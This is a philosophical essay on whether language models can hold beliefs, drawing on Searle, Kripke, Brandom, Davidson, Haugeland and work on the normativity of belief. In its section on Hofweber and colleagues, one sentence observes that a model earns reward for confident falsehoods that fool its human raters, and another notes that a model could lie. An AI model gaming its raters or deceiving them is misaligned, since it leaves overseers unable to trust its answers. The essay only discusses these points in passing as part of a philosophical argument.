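People often say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is too warm. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, explains such talk by comparing a thirsty man, a thirsty lawn and a French sentence that means "I am very thirsty". The man's desire to drink has intrinsic intentionality, and the sentence has derived intentionality. The lawn has neither, and people only describe it *as if* it were thirsty. Searle insists that as-if intentionality isn't a kind of intentionality. If behaving as if one had desires were enough for having them, a falling stone would want to reach the centre of the earth, and everything in the universe would have a mind.

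McCarthy wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle asks his readers to consider what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. They would need "direction of fit, propositional content, and conditions of satisfaction", and they would have to be able to be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He thinks that attributing beliefs to thermostats is enough to make a theory false. Such a theory would also be useless to psychology, he argues, because it could not explain how minds differ from livers.

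McCarthy replied that he had never meant to attribute beliefs to every machine. He thought it useful only when beliefs that obey certain axioms are the best way of expressing what someone knows about a system. For example, an adult might help a child predict what a thermostat will do by saying that a candle held under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy compares simple cases like this to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with one member or none, but a number system that left out 0 and 1 would be worse.

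A later reply is that Searle lists the features of rich human beliefs, while McCarthy is defining a much simpler state, one that varies with the facts and guides what the system does, so they may both be using the word "belief" properly. This answers half of Searle's list, since he accepts that a dog can believe its bone is under the tree, though that belief is neither dogmatic nor superstitious. But on his theory every belief, however simple, has a direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction. So a defender of the thermostat has to show that the candle makes the thermostat *wrong*, not just that it makes the thermostat switch off the furnace when its owners want it on. McCarthy's test doesn't show this, because attributing a belief to the thermostat can be useful whether or not the standard of correctness is the thermostat's own.

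The simpler definition may also leave out something reasoning requires. A thermostat can't use the temperature it registers to work out that the window must be open. Language models at least produce text containing such inferences, so they are better candidates for belief than thermostats are.

### Whether a belief must be able to become conscious

Searle came to see consciousness as what the thermostat lacks. The 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, and its argument doesn't depend on consciousness. But by 2010 he was describing the Chinese room as proof that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift.

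Searle can't hold that every belief is conscious, because a geographer still believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain when she is fast asleep. His *Connection Principle* is that an unconscious state has intrinsic intentionality only if it could in principle become conscious. He proposed it in a 1990 article, whose abstract Harnad (1990), in *Searle on Consciousness*, circulated to possible commentators. His argument relies on *aspectual shape*, the particular way in which a state represents its object, such as Madrid as the capital and not as the city where Cervantes died. According to Kurthen and Linke, in *The ontology of aspectual shape*, Searle holds that aspectual shape can't be explained in third-person terms, such as those of neurophysiology. But he also thinks that the geographer's belief consists only of neurophysiology while she sleeps. He concludes that the belief has its aspectual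 shape only because her brain can produce a conscious thought with that shape.

If a system could never be conscious, none of its states could become conscious thoughts, so on this principle it would have no beliefs, however well it answered questions about Spain. The principle also rules out many of the unconscious mental states in cognitive science, such as rules of grammar that no speaker could bring to mind. Searle thinks these are just brain processes that are useful to the organism. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such states count as mental.

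Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that no version of Searle's connection principle is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. On the version that would conflict, each unconscious state could itself have been conscious. But becoming conscious changes what a state does, and what a state does helps determine what kind of state it is. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, the unconscious state has some effects on what she guesses, but remembering the word has quite different effects, so the two may not be the same state. On a weaker version, a creature that is never conscious, and never could be, has no intentional states. Fodor and Lepore find this plausible but see no conflict with cognitive science, which studies creatures that are conscious at least some of the time.

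Only the weaker version bears on language models, so their objection to the stronger version doesn't help anyone defending unconscious belief in machines. But they also complain that Searle never explains why consciousness should make the difference, rather than relative humidity or the time of day. His appeal to aspectual shape is meant to explain this, but it has a gap. If the geographer books a train to Madrid when she needs a ministry, but not when she wants to see where Cervantes died, then the way she represents the city affects what she does. A theorist might use such differences in behavior to explain the aspect without mentioning consciousness. Searle has to show that these differences would always leave the aspect undetermined.

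Other philosophers separate belief from consciousness. Fred Dretske held that a state gets its content from the right history of selection or learning, whether or not anyone is aware of it. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) answers Searle with Millikan's theory of proper functions, which defines intentionality without reference to consciousness. Separately, Chalmers has argued that a being with no senses could still think, for instance about mathematics. If he is right, a model's lack of eyes and ears doesn't prove that it has no thoughts. But a thinker without senses might still be conscious, so his argument doesn't refute the Connection Principle.

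### Language models and the missing semantics

In Schank's time programmers wrote the rules, whereas a language model's weights come from training. The American writer Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* that this difference defeats the Chinese room argument. He imagines a graph that places animals by how deadly and how fast they are, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A model learns a far larger map, which uses thousands of numbers to place each word and puts "shoe" closer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright thinks a word's position represents its meaning, and that neither the man in the room nor his rulebook contains anything like it. Talking to Mounk in November 2026, he stressed that nobody tells the model what words mean and that it acquires these representations by learning to predict "gibberish symbols".

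The map alone doesn't answer Searle's Chinese room argument. A person with enough time and paper could do all of the model's arithmetic by hand, looking up the numbers for each Chinese character and multiplying them as instructed. She would have the whole map in front of her and still not know which numbers went with tigers. Wright therefore also needs the systems reply, and has to say that the map gives the symbols meaning for the system even though the person doing the arithmetic can't read the map.

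He expects the objection that the map relates words only to other words, and answers that newer models also process images. Someone can point a phone's camera at an apple, and the model will name it and suggest desserts. This is a version of the robot reply, and Searle would again say that the camera only supplies more symbols. His argument is meant to apply whatever the machine is connected to. The reply is stronger against other sceptics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Like Bender and Koller's objection to training on text alone, this comparison concerns a lack of contact with the world, which a camera might supply.

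Some of Wright's allies think that contact isn't necessary. According to *conceptual role semantics*, a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states, and Piantadosi and Hill apply this theory to language models. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that models capture patterns in what people say about the world, and that users interpret the results. It argues that even if a model's states are related to one another much as human concepts are, human concepts also depend on bodily experience and normative practices. This reply identifies a difference between models and humans, but to show that the difference matters, its defenders would need to argue that nothing other than such experience and practices could give a concept its content.

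Experiments have not settled the matter either. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used sentences that share a grammatical pattern but have unrelated meanings, and found that syntax and semantics are partly separable inside models, with semantic information clearest in the middle layers. But "semantic" here means information that matches what sentences mean to people. Searle could accept the result and still deny that the sentences mean anything to the model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise holds that structured internal representations, such as those of places and times, do not settle whether a model understands.

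According to CafeF's November 2026 report *Biết suy luận lẫn ghi nhớ*, the Harvard researcher David Weinberger uses the Chinese room to argue that the meaning of a computer's symbols comes from outside it. He adds that things matter to people, but not to computers, because people have living bodies that can be hurt and will die. This at least suggests what a machine might lack, which Searle's appeal to causal powers did not. But even if nothing matters to a model, it would take a further argument to show that its states aren't about anything.

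Wright wants to set consciousness aside and define understanding as information processing that is functionally comparable to what a brain does when a person understands. Searle would reject that definition, so Wright's defenders must show that the numbers for "tiger" are about tigers for the model itself, not only for researchers who already know what a tiger is. This requires a theory of what gives a state its content, and evidence that models meet the theory's conditions. Searle's defenders must explain why a camera's output is only more syntax but the signals from an eye are not, since a nerve impulse is no more like a tiger than a number is. If their answer is that brains are conscious, they must show that belief requires consciousness and that models have none, and the Chinese room doesn't establish either claim.

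## Whether truth is a norm for belief or only a property of it

A theory of what gives a state its content must also explain how the state can be wrong. Normativists hold that a false belief falls short of a requirement, and therefore that nothing can have beliefs unless some "ought" applies to it or to its states. Anti-normativists hold that a false belief is wrong only in the sense that it is false. The difference matters for language models because it is much easier to see how a network could contain a falsehood than how it could be under an obligation.

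### Plus and quus

The present debate goes back to Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops a sceptical argument that Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose a girl has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that until now she has used "+" for a different function, *quus*:

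- If x and y are both smaller than 57, x quus y is x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

All the girl's earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but he wants a fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus. She may remember telling herself to put two heaps of marbles together and count them, but he can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it gives odd results for large heaps.

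Kripke raises three objections to the natural answer that she meant plus because she was disposed to say "125" if asked. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in during her lifetime, while addition covers them all. Second, she is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and if she meant whatever function her answers follow, none of them would be mistakes. The third objection, which started the debate about norms, is that a disposition concerns what she *will* answer, but if she meant plus and wants to keep to what she meant, 125 is what she *should* answer.

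The same question arises for a language model that puts most of its probability on "125". Its weights determine what it is likely to produce, but it isn't obvious that they also determine whether "5" would be a mistake on its part or just an unlikely output.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hannah Ginsborg thinks a speaker means something by a word if the speaker is disposed both to use it in a certain way and to regard those uses as appropriate. On her view, the second disposition distinguishes a speaker from a parrot or an automaton, and the speaker needn't grasp a rule or a meaning first. Critics reply that it is hard to make sense of regarding a use as appropriate without already taking the word to have a meaning. Applying the view to a language model raises a further difficulty. If a user asks whether "125" was the right answer, the model's "yes" is one more output,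 and someone would have to show that it expresses an attitude.

### The case for a norm of truth

In 1989 Paul Boghossian argued that meaning is normative. If "green" means green, then applying the word to a thing is correct if and only if the thing is green. So facts about meaning imply facts about which uses are correct, and he thought these were facts about how a speaker should use the word.

Nobody disputes the claim about correctness, but sceptics such as Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that it implies any "ought". In *Against Content Normativity* (2009) they call it "normatively innocent". Some normativists answer that when we call a performance of the Moonlight Sonata correct, we say both that the pianist played certain notes and that playing those notes is what makes such a performance correct. But even if "correct" often works like this, it doesn't follow that it does so when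 philosophers use it to mean "true".

Boghossian later argued that content is normative because belief is essentially normative and nobody could grasp what content is without grasping its role in belief. The second premise is doubtful. He supports it by claiming that the concept of desire depends on the concept of belief, but developmental psychologists have found that children acquire the concept of desire first. The first premise alone still raises a problem for the claim that machines have beliefs.

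Ralph Wedgwood defends that step by arguing that a person's rational dispositions make a state a belief. He holds that rationality can't be explained without norms, and that the basic norm is that a belief is correct if and only if what the person believes is true.

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, start from how people decide what to believe. A woman who wonders whether to believe that her train leaves at nine checks the timetable and doesn't ask whether the belief would be comforting. Once she has settled whether the train leaves at nine, she has also settled what to believe. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because she seems to look through the question about her belief to the question about the train. Shah and Velleman explain it by arguing that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness. To think of an attitude as a belief, rather than an assumption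 or a piece of imagining, is partly to hold that it is correct if and only if it is true. So anyone who asks whether to *believe* something has already accepted that the answer depends on whether it is true.

Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, deny that a norm of truth can explain transparency, the way the question of what to believe gives way to the question of what is true. One reason to doubt that it can is that people often knowingly break norms they accept. A man can admit that he ought to keep a promise and still break it, but he can't decide to believe that his train leaves at ten while admitting that it leaves at nine. If truth were only a norm for belief, we might expect some deliberate violations. Perhaps anyone who asks what to believe is already trying to find out what is true, in which case that aim explains transparency and no norm is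 needed.

Shah and Velleman's argument is also limited in what it could prove about other creatures, because it concerns what it takes to *think of* an attitude as a belief, rather than what it takes to have one. A dog that believes its bone is under the tree has probably never thought of any attitude as a belief. Unless having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, a model could believe things without holding its states to a standard of truth.

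### Stating the norm

Normativists need a formulation of the norm that people could comply with. There are three obvious candidates, where p stands for any proposition:

- *Correctness*: the belief that p is correct if and only if p.
- *All and only truths*: one ought to believe that p if and only if p.
- *Only truths*: one ought to believe that p only if p.

*Correctness* doesn't require anyone to do anything, so it can't require the impossible. Anti-normativists can accept it for the same reason. The other two contain the "ought" that normativists want.

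Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2007 that no such "ought" holds for belief, because a person ought to do something only if she can do it. The requirement to believe *all and only truths* fails this test because it requires everyone to believe every truth, including those too long and complicated for a human being to entertain.

*Only truths* avoids this by requiring almost nothing. If it isn't raining, the norm implies that nobody is obliged to believe that it is raining, but it doesn't imply that anyone is obliged *not* to believe it. Someone who believes every falsehood he hears therefore doesn't violate the norm. If it is raining, the norm implies nothing about what anyone ought to believe.

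Wedgwood suggested limiting the requirement to propositions that a person considers, so that she ought to believe what she considers if and only if it is true. This removes the truths that are too long to think about, but Bykvist and Hattiangadi have another kind of example, which they call a *blindspot*:

*It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining.*

Suppose a woman considers the proposition that it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining, and suppose the proposition is true. On Wedgwood's version of the norm, she ought to believe it. But if she did, she would believe that it is raining, and the proposition would be false. So she can't believe it while the norm still requires her to. *Unbelievable thoughts and doxastic oughts* replies that this objection relies on a faulty assumption about how such "oughts" combine.

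A simpler solution turns the norm into a prohibition. Raleigh's *Belief Norms and Blindspots* proposes that one ought *not* to believe that p if and only if p is false. People can refrain from believing any number of falsehoods, including those they will never think of, and they can easily refrain from believing a blindspot. Daniel Whiting had reached an equivalent norm by replacing "ought" with "may", so that one may believe that p if and only if p is true.

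Raleigh's norm doesn't forbid the woman to believe the blindspot while it is true, but as soon as she believes it, it becomes false and the norm forbids it. Raleigh doesn't consider this a defect, and it seems tolerable. A rule that people may sit in a bird hide only while it is empty would work the same way. The rule would be useless to birdwatchers, but they could obey it by staying out.

Others object that a prohibition is too weak, because it doesn't explain why someone with overwhelming evidence should form a belief. Anything without beliefs, whether a person or a stone, would comply perfectly. Raleigh thinks that a norm of theoretical rationality should not oblige people to form beliefs. Normativists can therefore state a norm of truth that people are able to obey, though this doesn't show that such a norm exists.

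### Whether the norm could guide anyone

Glüer and Wikforss argue that a truth norm couldn't guide a believer even if it existed. Suppose a man deciding whether to believe that it is raining consults the norm that he ought to believe it if and only if it is true. To apply the norm, he first has to determine whether it is raining. By then he already has a belief about the rain, so the norm can't help him form it. If he had reached the opposite belief, he would have judged that one to satisfy the norm too. They compare the norm to an oracle that always tells people to work out the answer for themselves.

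Steglich-Petersen, in *The No Guidance Argument*, answers that the norm guides people at an earlier stage, by determining what they look into. Someone who thought he ought to believe whatever is pleasant would investigate how he would feel if he believed it was raining, whereas someone who accepts the truth norm would look out of the window. The norm a person accepts can therefore affect what he believes. Steglich-Petersen also denies that belief is essentially normative, so he isn't defending normativism here.

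Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, also rejects the norm but makes a similar concession. A person who wants to avoid false beliefs can follow advice such as "believe something only if your informants are experts", and she can find out whether they are experts before she makes up her mind.

These replies work if guidance includes directing an inquiry. Few norms would meet a critic's stricter demand that a norm help with the very decision it governs. A doctor who ought to prescribe the drug that will cure her patient also has to work out which drug that is, and nobody concludes that the norm has no influence on her. Some normativists avoid the problem by applying the "ought" to beliefs instead of believers, just as a map is supposed to represent the terrain accurately even though it can't follow instructions. This version would suit a machine well, since its states could be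 subject to the norm without the machine understanding or obeying anything. But a map has this standard because people designed it to be accurate, so a normativist who relies on the comparison has to explain what gives beliefs their standard.

### Whether truth matters when nobody cares about it

Papineau objects that truth matters only when some moral or personal value makes it matter. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, and a football fan has personal reasons to get the fixture list right. These ordinary values no more require special norms of belief than careful driving requires special norms for cars. Where no such value is at stake, Papineau thinks nothing is wrong with a false belief. His example is a false belief about the number of blades of grass on his lawn, which the believer will never act on or pass on to anyone.

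In a harder case, John has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. He feels well, assumes he doesn't have it, and never takes the simple test that would tell him. If the truth would make no practical difference to anyone, his mistake only spares him distress. Papineau says John has done nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks John's belief violates a norm has to weigh the violation against the distress it spares him, and Papineau doubts that this comparison makes sense.

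He allows that people would call John's belief unjustified, but he compares this to calling a chess move the best one. If a player doesn't care about winning, and winning would badly upset her opponent, it may not be true that she ought to make the best move.

A normativist can reply that truth is more like the rules of chess than like winning. Moving a bishop straight up the board is illegal even if the player does not care about the game. Likewise, John's belief is defective because it is false, however much it helps him. On this reply, the norm is constitutive of belief, so a state not subject to it would be a hope or a daydream instead. Wedgwood's view has this consequence, and it also explains why Papineau's examples sound right, since a belief can be defective even when its owner has no good reason to change it.

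The reply keeps the norm but weakens it. An adult who moves a bishop illegally to let a small child win has still broken the rule, but that alone is no reason against the move. Normativists will add that people can give up chess but not believing. This is true, but an activity doesn't create reasons merely by being unavoidable. Papineau therefore seems right that being constitutive doesn't give a norm authority over what people ought to do. His examples don't show that belief lacks a constitutive standard, though, and such a standard could still disqualify machines from having beliefs.

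### Norms on intention

Intention has no close counterpart to the norm of truth. A geographer who intends to fly to Madrid on Friday, and cancels because her mother is ill, has an intention that will never be fulfilled, but she hasn't made a mistake. The usual norms for intention concern how a person's attitudes fit together:

- *Consistency*: one ought not to intend several things while believing that they can't all be done.
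- *Means-end coherence*: one ought, if one intends an end and believes that it requires a certain step, to intend that step.

The geographer would break the norm of consistency if she intended to spend all of Friday in Madrid and all of Friday in Seville. She would break the norm of means-end coherence if she intended to fly, believed she had to buy a ticket, and did not intend to buy one.

The position of the "ought" matters. Suppose a man intends to poison his uncle and believes that he must buy arsenic to do it. If the norm were that, given this intention, he ought to buy arsenic, his wicked plan would oblige him to carry it out. The formulation above applies the "ought" to the whole combination, so he can also comply by giving up the plan.

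Philosophers disagree about whether these requirements are norms in their own right or only reflect people's reasons for acting. Papineau's approach to belief also suggests an objection to treating them as norms. If the poisoner never buys arsenic, his incoherence has only good effects. A normativist can answer that he is still irrational, and that someone who never took any steps towards an end wouldn't intend it at all. Searle, who thought that rationality is built into intentional states, would agree. But the second part of that answer doesn't need an "ought". An intention may partly be a tendency to take the necessary steps and drop conflicting plans, in which case we can look for these tendencies to investigate whether a system has intentions.

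### Two verdicts on language models

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman uses this debate to argue against machine belief. She divides views of belief into three groups. Some philosophers deny that belief has any norms. *Mere constitutivists* allow that it may have one, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. *Normativists* hold that the norm amounts to more than that. She argues that if mere constitutivism or normativism is correct, the structure of language models prevents them from having attitudes such as beliefs or intentions.

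By including mere constitutivism, she makes the argument much harder to avoid. A defender of machine belief now has to show either that belief has no constitutive standard at all or that a model's states can be subject to one. Replying, with Papineau, that truth gives nobody a reason to believe anything isn't enough. Despite the title of his paper, Papineau might even be a mere constitutivist himself, since he allows that norms may constitute belief in some sense and denies only that anything genuinely prescriptive follows.

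In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024, revised November 2025), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that some models' states can be rational. They accept that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If a woman imagines that she is head chef at a French restaurant, being false doesn't make the imagining defective. If she believes it, falsity alone makes the belief defective, even if the belief gives her confidence in the kitchen.

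Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are supposed to be true. A model that developers have trained only to predict text is supposed to match its training data. If most of that data said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a state that represented Sydney as the capital would be false, but it would be doing what it is supposed to do, because it would help the model predict the text. They conclude that models at this stage generally have no beliefs, even if they contain a detailed representation of the world.

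Further training can change this. If people reward truthful answers, the internal states gain a new function, and truth can become part of their standard of correctness. Hofweber and colleagues think that a suitably connected camera could have a similar effect, as could training on text that developers choose *because* it is true. Text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough, because the standard depends on the states' function.

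This directly answers an argument from constitutive norms, but it relies on a disputed account of where such norms come from. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, human raters reward what they *believe* to be true, so a confident falsehood that fools them earns the same reward as a truth. The vending machine raises another problem, because its accepting American quarters counts as a mistake only after its owners move it to Panama. If a model's states are supposed to be true only because its developers want true answers, that standard derives from the developers' purposes, just as the machine's derives from its owners'. Avoiding this conclusion requires an argument that training itself can give a state a purpose, whatever the developers had in mind. Someone who accepts Ginsborg's appeal to attitudes of appropriateness would want more, because a state can have a purpose in a system that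 has no view about whether the state achieves it.

### When a model ought to be coherent

If a model has beliefs, it may also be obliged to make them consistent. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being *irrational*, which is failing to meet the norms of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, from being *arational*, which is not being subject to those norms at all, like a toaster.

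Human beings learn from a world that contains no contradictions, whereas a language model learns from websites that constantly contradict each other. Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained only on such text has no reason to be consistent, because consistency would interfere with matching the text. But if later training makes its beliefs aim at truth, contradictory beliefs guarantee a failure, since one of them must be false. The norm of consistency therefore follows from the standard of truth and applies only to models that have that standard.

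They extend this to degrees of belief, or *credences*. A model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to propositions, so they need a way to get from one to the other. They ask the model whether p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", and do the same for the ways of dissenting. The credence is then:

credence in p = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

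Suppose a model is asked whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, and gives a probability of 0.72 to assent, 0.08 to dissent and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question. Excluding the replies that avoid the question, its credence is 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 0.9. This definition of credence depends only on the model's answers, so it would fail for a model that could lie.

The case for coherent credences, meaning credences that obey the laws of probability, comes from a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth, with a true proposition counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it is raining and 0.5 that it isn't. These are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. Their inaccuracy is 0.34 if it is raining and 0.74 if it isn't, while credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would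 have scored lower in both cases, at 0.32 and 0.72. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whichever propositions are true. So a system that aims at accuracy has grounds to avoid incoherent credences, though the theorem does not show that any particular system has that aim.

Hofweber and colleagues don't apply norms for *revising* beliefs to present models, because they see no clear sense in which a model has evidence. When developers retrain a model to correct an error, they change it from outside, and it isn't responding to a reason. This argument is less convincing for a model that searches the web during a task and changes its answer because of what it finds. Its weights stay the same, and the information it finds is at least arguably evidence that it has.

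Even where the norms apply, inconsistent answers are hard to interpret. A model that contradicts itself may be violating the norm of coherence, or it may be reproducing contradictions in its training text, as its earlier training required. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a model from scratch on text whose consistency they control. Hofweber and colleagues report that in related experiments the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the data were, while its revisions fell far short of what probability theory recommends. They take the first result as evidence that rational norms have an effect. But a system that merely copied the statistics of its data would also track their incoherence, so the result is weak evidence that any norm has an effect.

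### If there are no norms of belief

If the anti-normativists are right, and beliefs have correctness conditions but no norms, then Hernandez Flowerman's argument no longer applies, and nobody can rule out machine belief on the ground that a model can't be required to believe the truth. The claim that only mental states have standards "in their own right" also becomes less mysterious, because it can only mean that they have their content in their own right.

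Anti-normativism removes an argument against machine belief without supplying one in its favour. A sentence about Madrid in an atlas has a correctness condition and is under no norm of belief, but the atlas believes nothing. Anti-normativists also can't distinguish belief from imagining by saying that only belief is supposed to be true, so they usually have to distinguish the two by what each state does. For example, believing that there is a step in front of him makes a man lift his foot, but only imagining one doesn't.

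In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act. An anti-normativist who wants to credit a model with the belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain needs evidence of both: a state inside the model that is about Madrid, and a tendency for that state to affect what the model does when it books a train or answers a different question about Spain. A normativist needs the same evidence and must also show that the state is supposed to be true. The anti-normativist therefore has less to prove, but must still show that something in the model is about Madrid, which Searle disputed.

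## The view that thinking requires taking on commitments

Searle attributed aboutness to the causal powers of the brain and treated private belief as more basic than public commitment. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars reversed that order, and Robert Brandom developed his view. On this view, a geographer can think that Madrid is the capital of Spain only because she belongs to a practice in which people make claims, hold one another to them, ask for reasons and rely on the answers.

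### Sellars on moves in a language

Sellars compared speaking a language to playing a game. A driver sees a traffic light and says, or thinks, "The light is red." Sellars called this a *language-entry* transition, because something outside language prompts a move inside it. The driver then infers "I must stop", which is a move within language. Finally, the driver thinks "I shall brake now" and presses the pedal, which is a *language-departure* transition. For Sellars, "red" gets its meaning from its role in all these moves. A doorbell that rang whenever something red came near would respond to red things, but nothing would follow from its ringing.

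In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagined a community whose members talk about public objects but never about thoughts. A man called Jones notices that they behave intelligently even when silent, and explains this by supposing that they have inner episodes resembling speech. The story shows how people could have modelled the concept of a thought on the concept of a spoken claim. It doesn't show that the community had no thoughts before Jones proposed his explanation. Searle could accept the story as an account of how people learned to talk about their minds.

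Sellars also faced a regress. Nobody could learn a first language by obeying its rules, because a learner would already need a language to understand them. He therefore separated what somebody ought to *do* from how something ought to *be*. A clock ought to chime on the quarter-hour, and since the clock can't obey a rule, its owner ought to make sure that it does. Small children ought to say "red" when they see red things, and their parents ought to train them to. A child becomes a full speaker when she can judge her own responses and other people's by the same standard. A language model in training is at least like the clock, since its developers make sure its outputs are as they ought to be, but it is much harder to say whether a model ever judges its own outputs.

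### Brandom's scorekeeping and the parrot

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Anyone who asserts a claim takes on a commitment to it and lets others use it as a premise. If others challenge the claim, the speaker has to show an *entitlement*, meaning a right to make it. Each participant keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to.

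A story from Sellars shows how the scores can differ. John sells ties and has just installed electric lighting in his shop. He shows a customer a tie and says it is green, but in daylight it is blue. The customer, who knows that the lighting changes how colors look, counts John as committed to the tie's being green, and therefore to its not being blue. But the customer doesn't count John as entitled to the claim, and doesn't accept it himself. Once they have looked at the tie outside, John should withdraw the claim.

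Brandom often introduces his philosophy, as Wanderer, in *Parrots*, points out, by asking what distinguishes a person who says "That's red" from a parrot that makes the same noise whenever it sees something red. Brandom supposes that the parrot is just as reliable as the person. Its reliability doesn't impress him, because thermostats and land mines also respond reliably to their surroundings. A shopper who says that a pepper on a market stall is red, by contrast, is thereby committed to a good deal:

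- The pepper is coloured.
- It isn't green all over.
- It is ripe, if all red peppers are ripe.
- It would look red to other people in daylight.
- It will do if she has promised to bring home a red pepper.
- She must defend the claim or withdraw it if someone points out that the stall has a red awning.

The parrot isn't committed to any of this. If it squawks "That's red" and then "That's green" at the same pepper, it hasn't contradicted itself, because it has only made two noises.

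A language model does far better than the parrot on this list. Given the sentence about the pepper, it can generate the consequences and explain why the awning matters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that there is still a mismatch, because Brandom's theory is about whole propositions while a network processes continuous quantities. This objection seems weak, because neurons don't process whole propositions either, and Brandom locates inference in what speakers do, regardless of the mechanism.

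*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes the more serious point that a model's outputs prompt people to keep score, but the model keeps no score itself. For Brandom, keeping score also means holding people to what they have said. A model can point out that a user has contradicted something she said earlier, but that may not amount to holding her to it.

Searle would object that holding someone to a claim already requires a mind. Brandom replies that the practice can begin with behavior. In one of his examples, members of a tribe may enter a hut only if they display a certain leaf, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. Brandom therefore doesn't have to assume that they already have thoughts about permission, but he still has to explain when such a tribe has a norm and not just a habit of beating people who enter without the leaf.

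### Davidson on error, and Searle on dogs

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, also held that thought depends on language. He gave his argument in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Having beliefs requires having the concept of belief.
2. Having that concept requires grasping that a belief can be false.
3. Only a creature that communicates in language can grasp this.
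4. So only such creatures have beliefs.

Davidson supports the first premise with the example of surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. If he is surprised, and not merely startled, he realises that his belief was false, so he has a thought about his own belief. Davidson supports the third premise by describing two speakers who respond to the same object and to each other. When one calls an animal a cow and the other calls it a horse, each can form the idea that they share a world and that someone is wrong about it.

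The argument implies that dogs have no beliefs. Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Searle replied that an animal can correct a belief without thinking about beliefs, and that the dog does so if it leaves the oak when it sees the cat jump down from the maple.

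Searle seems right about this, since people correct most of their own small errors, such as reaching for a cup on the wrong side of the desk, without thinking about what they believed. Davidson has a stronger point when he asks exactly what the dog believes, because nothing it does shows whether it thinks of the tree as an oak or as the oldest tree in sight. But this is a reason to doubt the content of the dog's belief, not to deny that it has one.

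Unlike the dog, language models produce fluent text about false beliefs, including admissions of mistakes. But a model that processes only text never responds to a cow or a horse alongside its user, as the dog can. Davidson's argument would therefore imply that it cannot think, because it doesn't share a world with its user.

### Haugeland and Smith on holding oneself to the world

If standards come from what a community enforces, the whole community could apparently never be wrong. John Haugeland tried to explain how a thinker can answer to the things she thinks about as well as to other people. Suppose a chemist seals some substances in a flask, lets them react, and finds that they now weigh less, which her theory rules out. She checks the scales and looks for a leak. If she finds no fault, she has to revise the theory or give it up. In Haugeland's view, her claims are about the chemicals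 because her methods can produce a result that her theory rules out, and because she won't accept the conflict when they do.

Haugeland complained in 1979 that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith built on his work in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith separates *reckoning*, the calculation that computers excel at, from *judgment*, which requires commitment to the world and responsibility for how one deals with it. A thinker capable of judgment distinguishes her representations from what they represent, and defers to the world when the two differ. If a car's navigation screen shows the car driving across a lake, the driver looks through the windscreen and believes what she sees. The navigation system can't make this check, because it has only its map and its signal.

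Smith wrote before chatbots became popular, and part of his contrast has since narrowed. A model that writes a program, runs it and rewrites it after an error message has a check outside its own text. This doesn't settle whether the model cares that the program works. A machine could care if caring just means persistently refusing to tolerate such conflicts. If caring means more than that, Haugeland and Smith need to explain how anyone could tell whether something cares.

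### What it takes to assert something

A dog can have beliefs without asserting anything, so commitment may matter more to assertion than to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive accounts of assertion, which might say that a speaker expresses a belief, from normative accounts, which treat norms as essential to assertion. On a commitment account, an engineer who asserts that a bridge is safe takes on a duty to justify the claim. She also allows others to repeat it and refer any challenge back to her, and she has something to lose if she had no good grounds for it. The computational linguist David Schlangen (2025) holds that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences, which can range from mild annoyance to loss of liberty.

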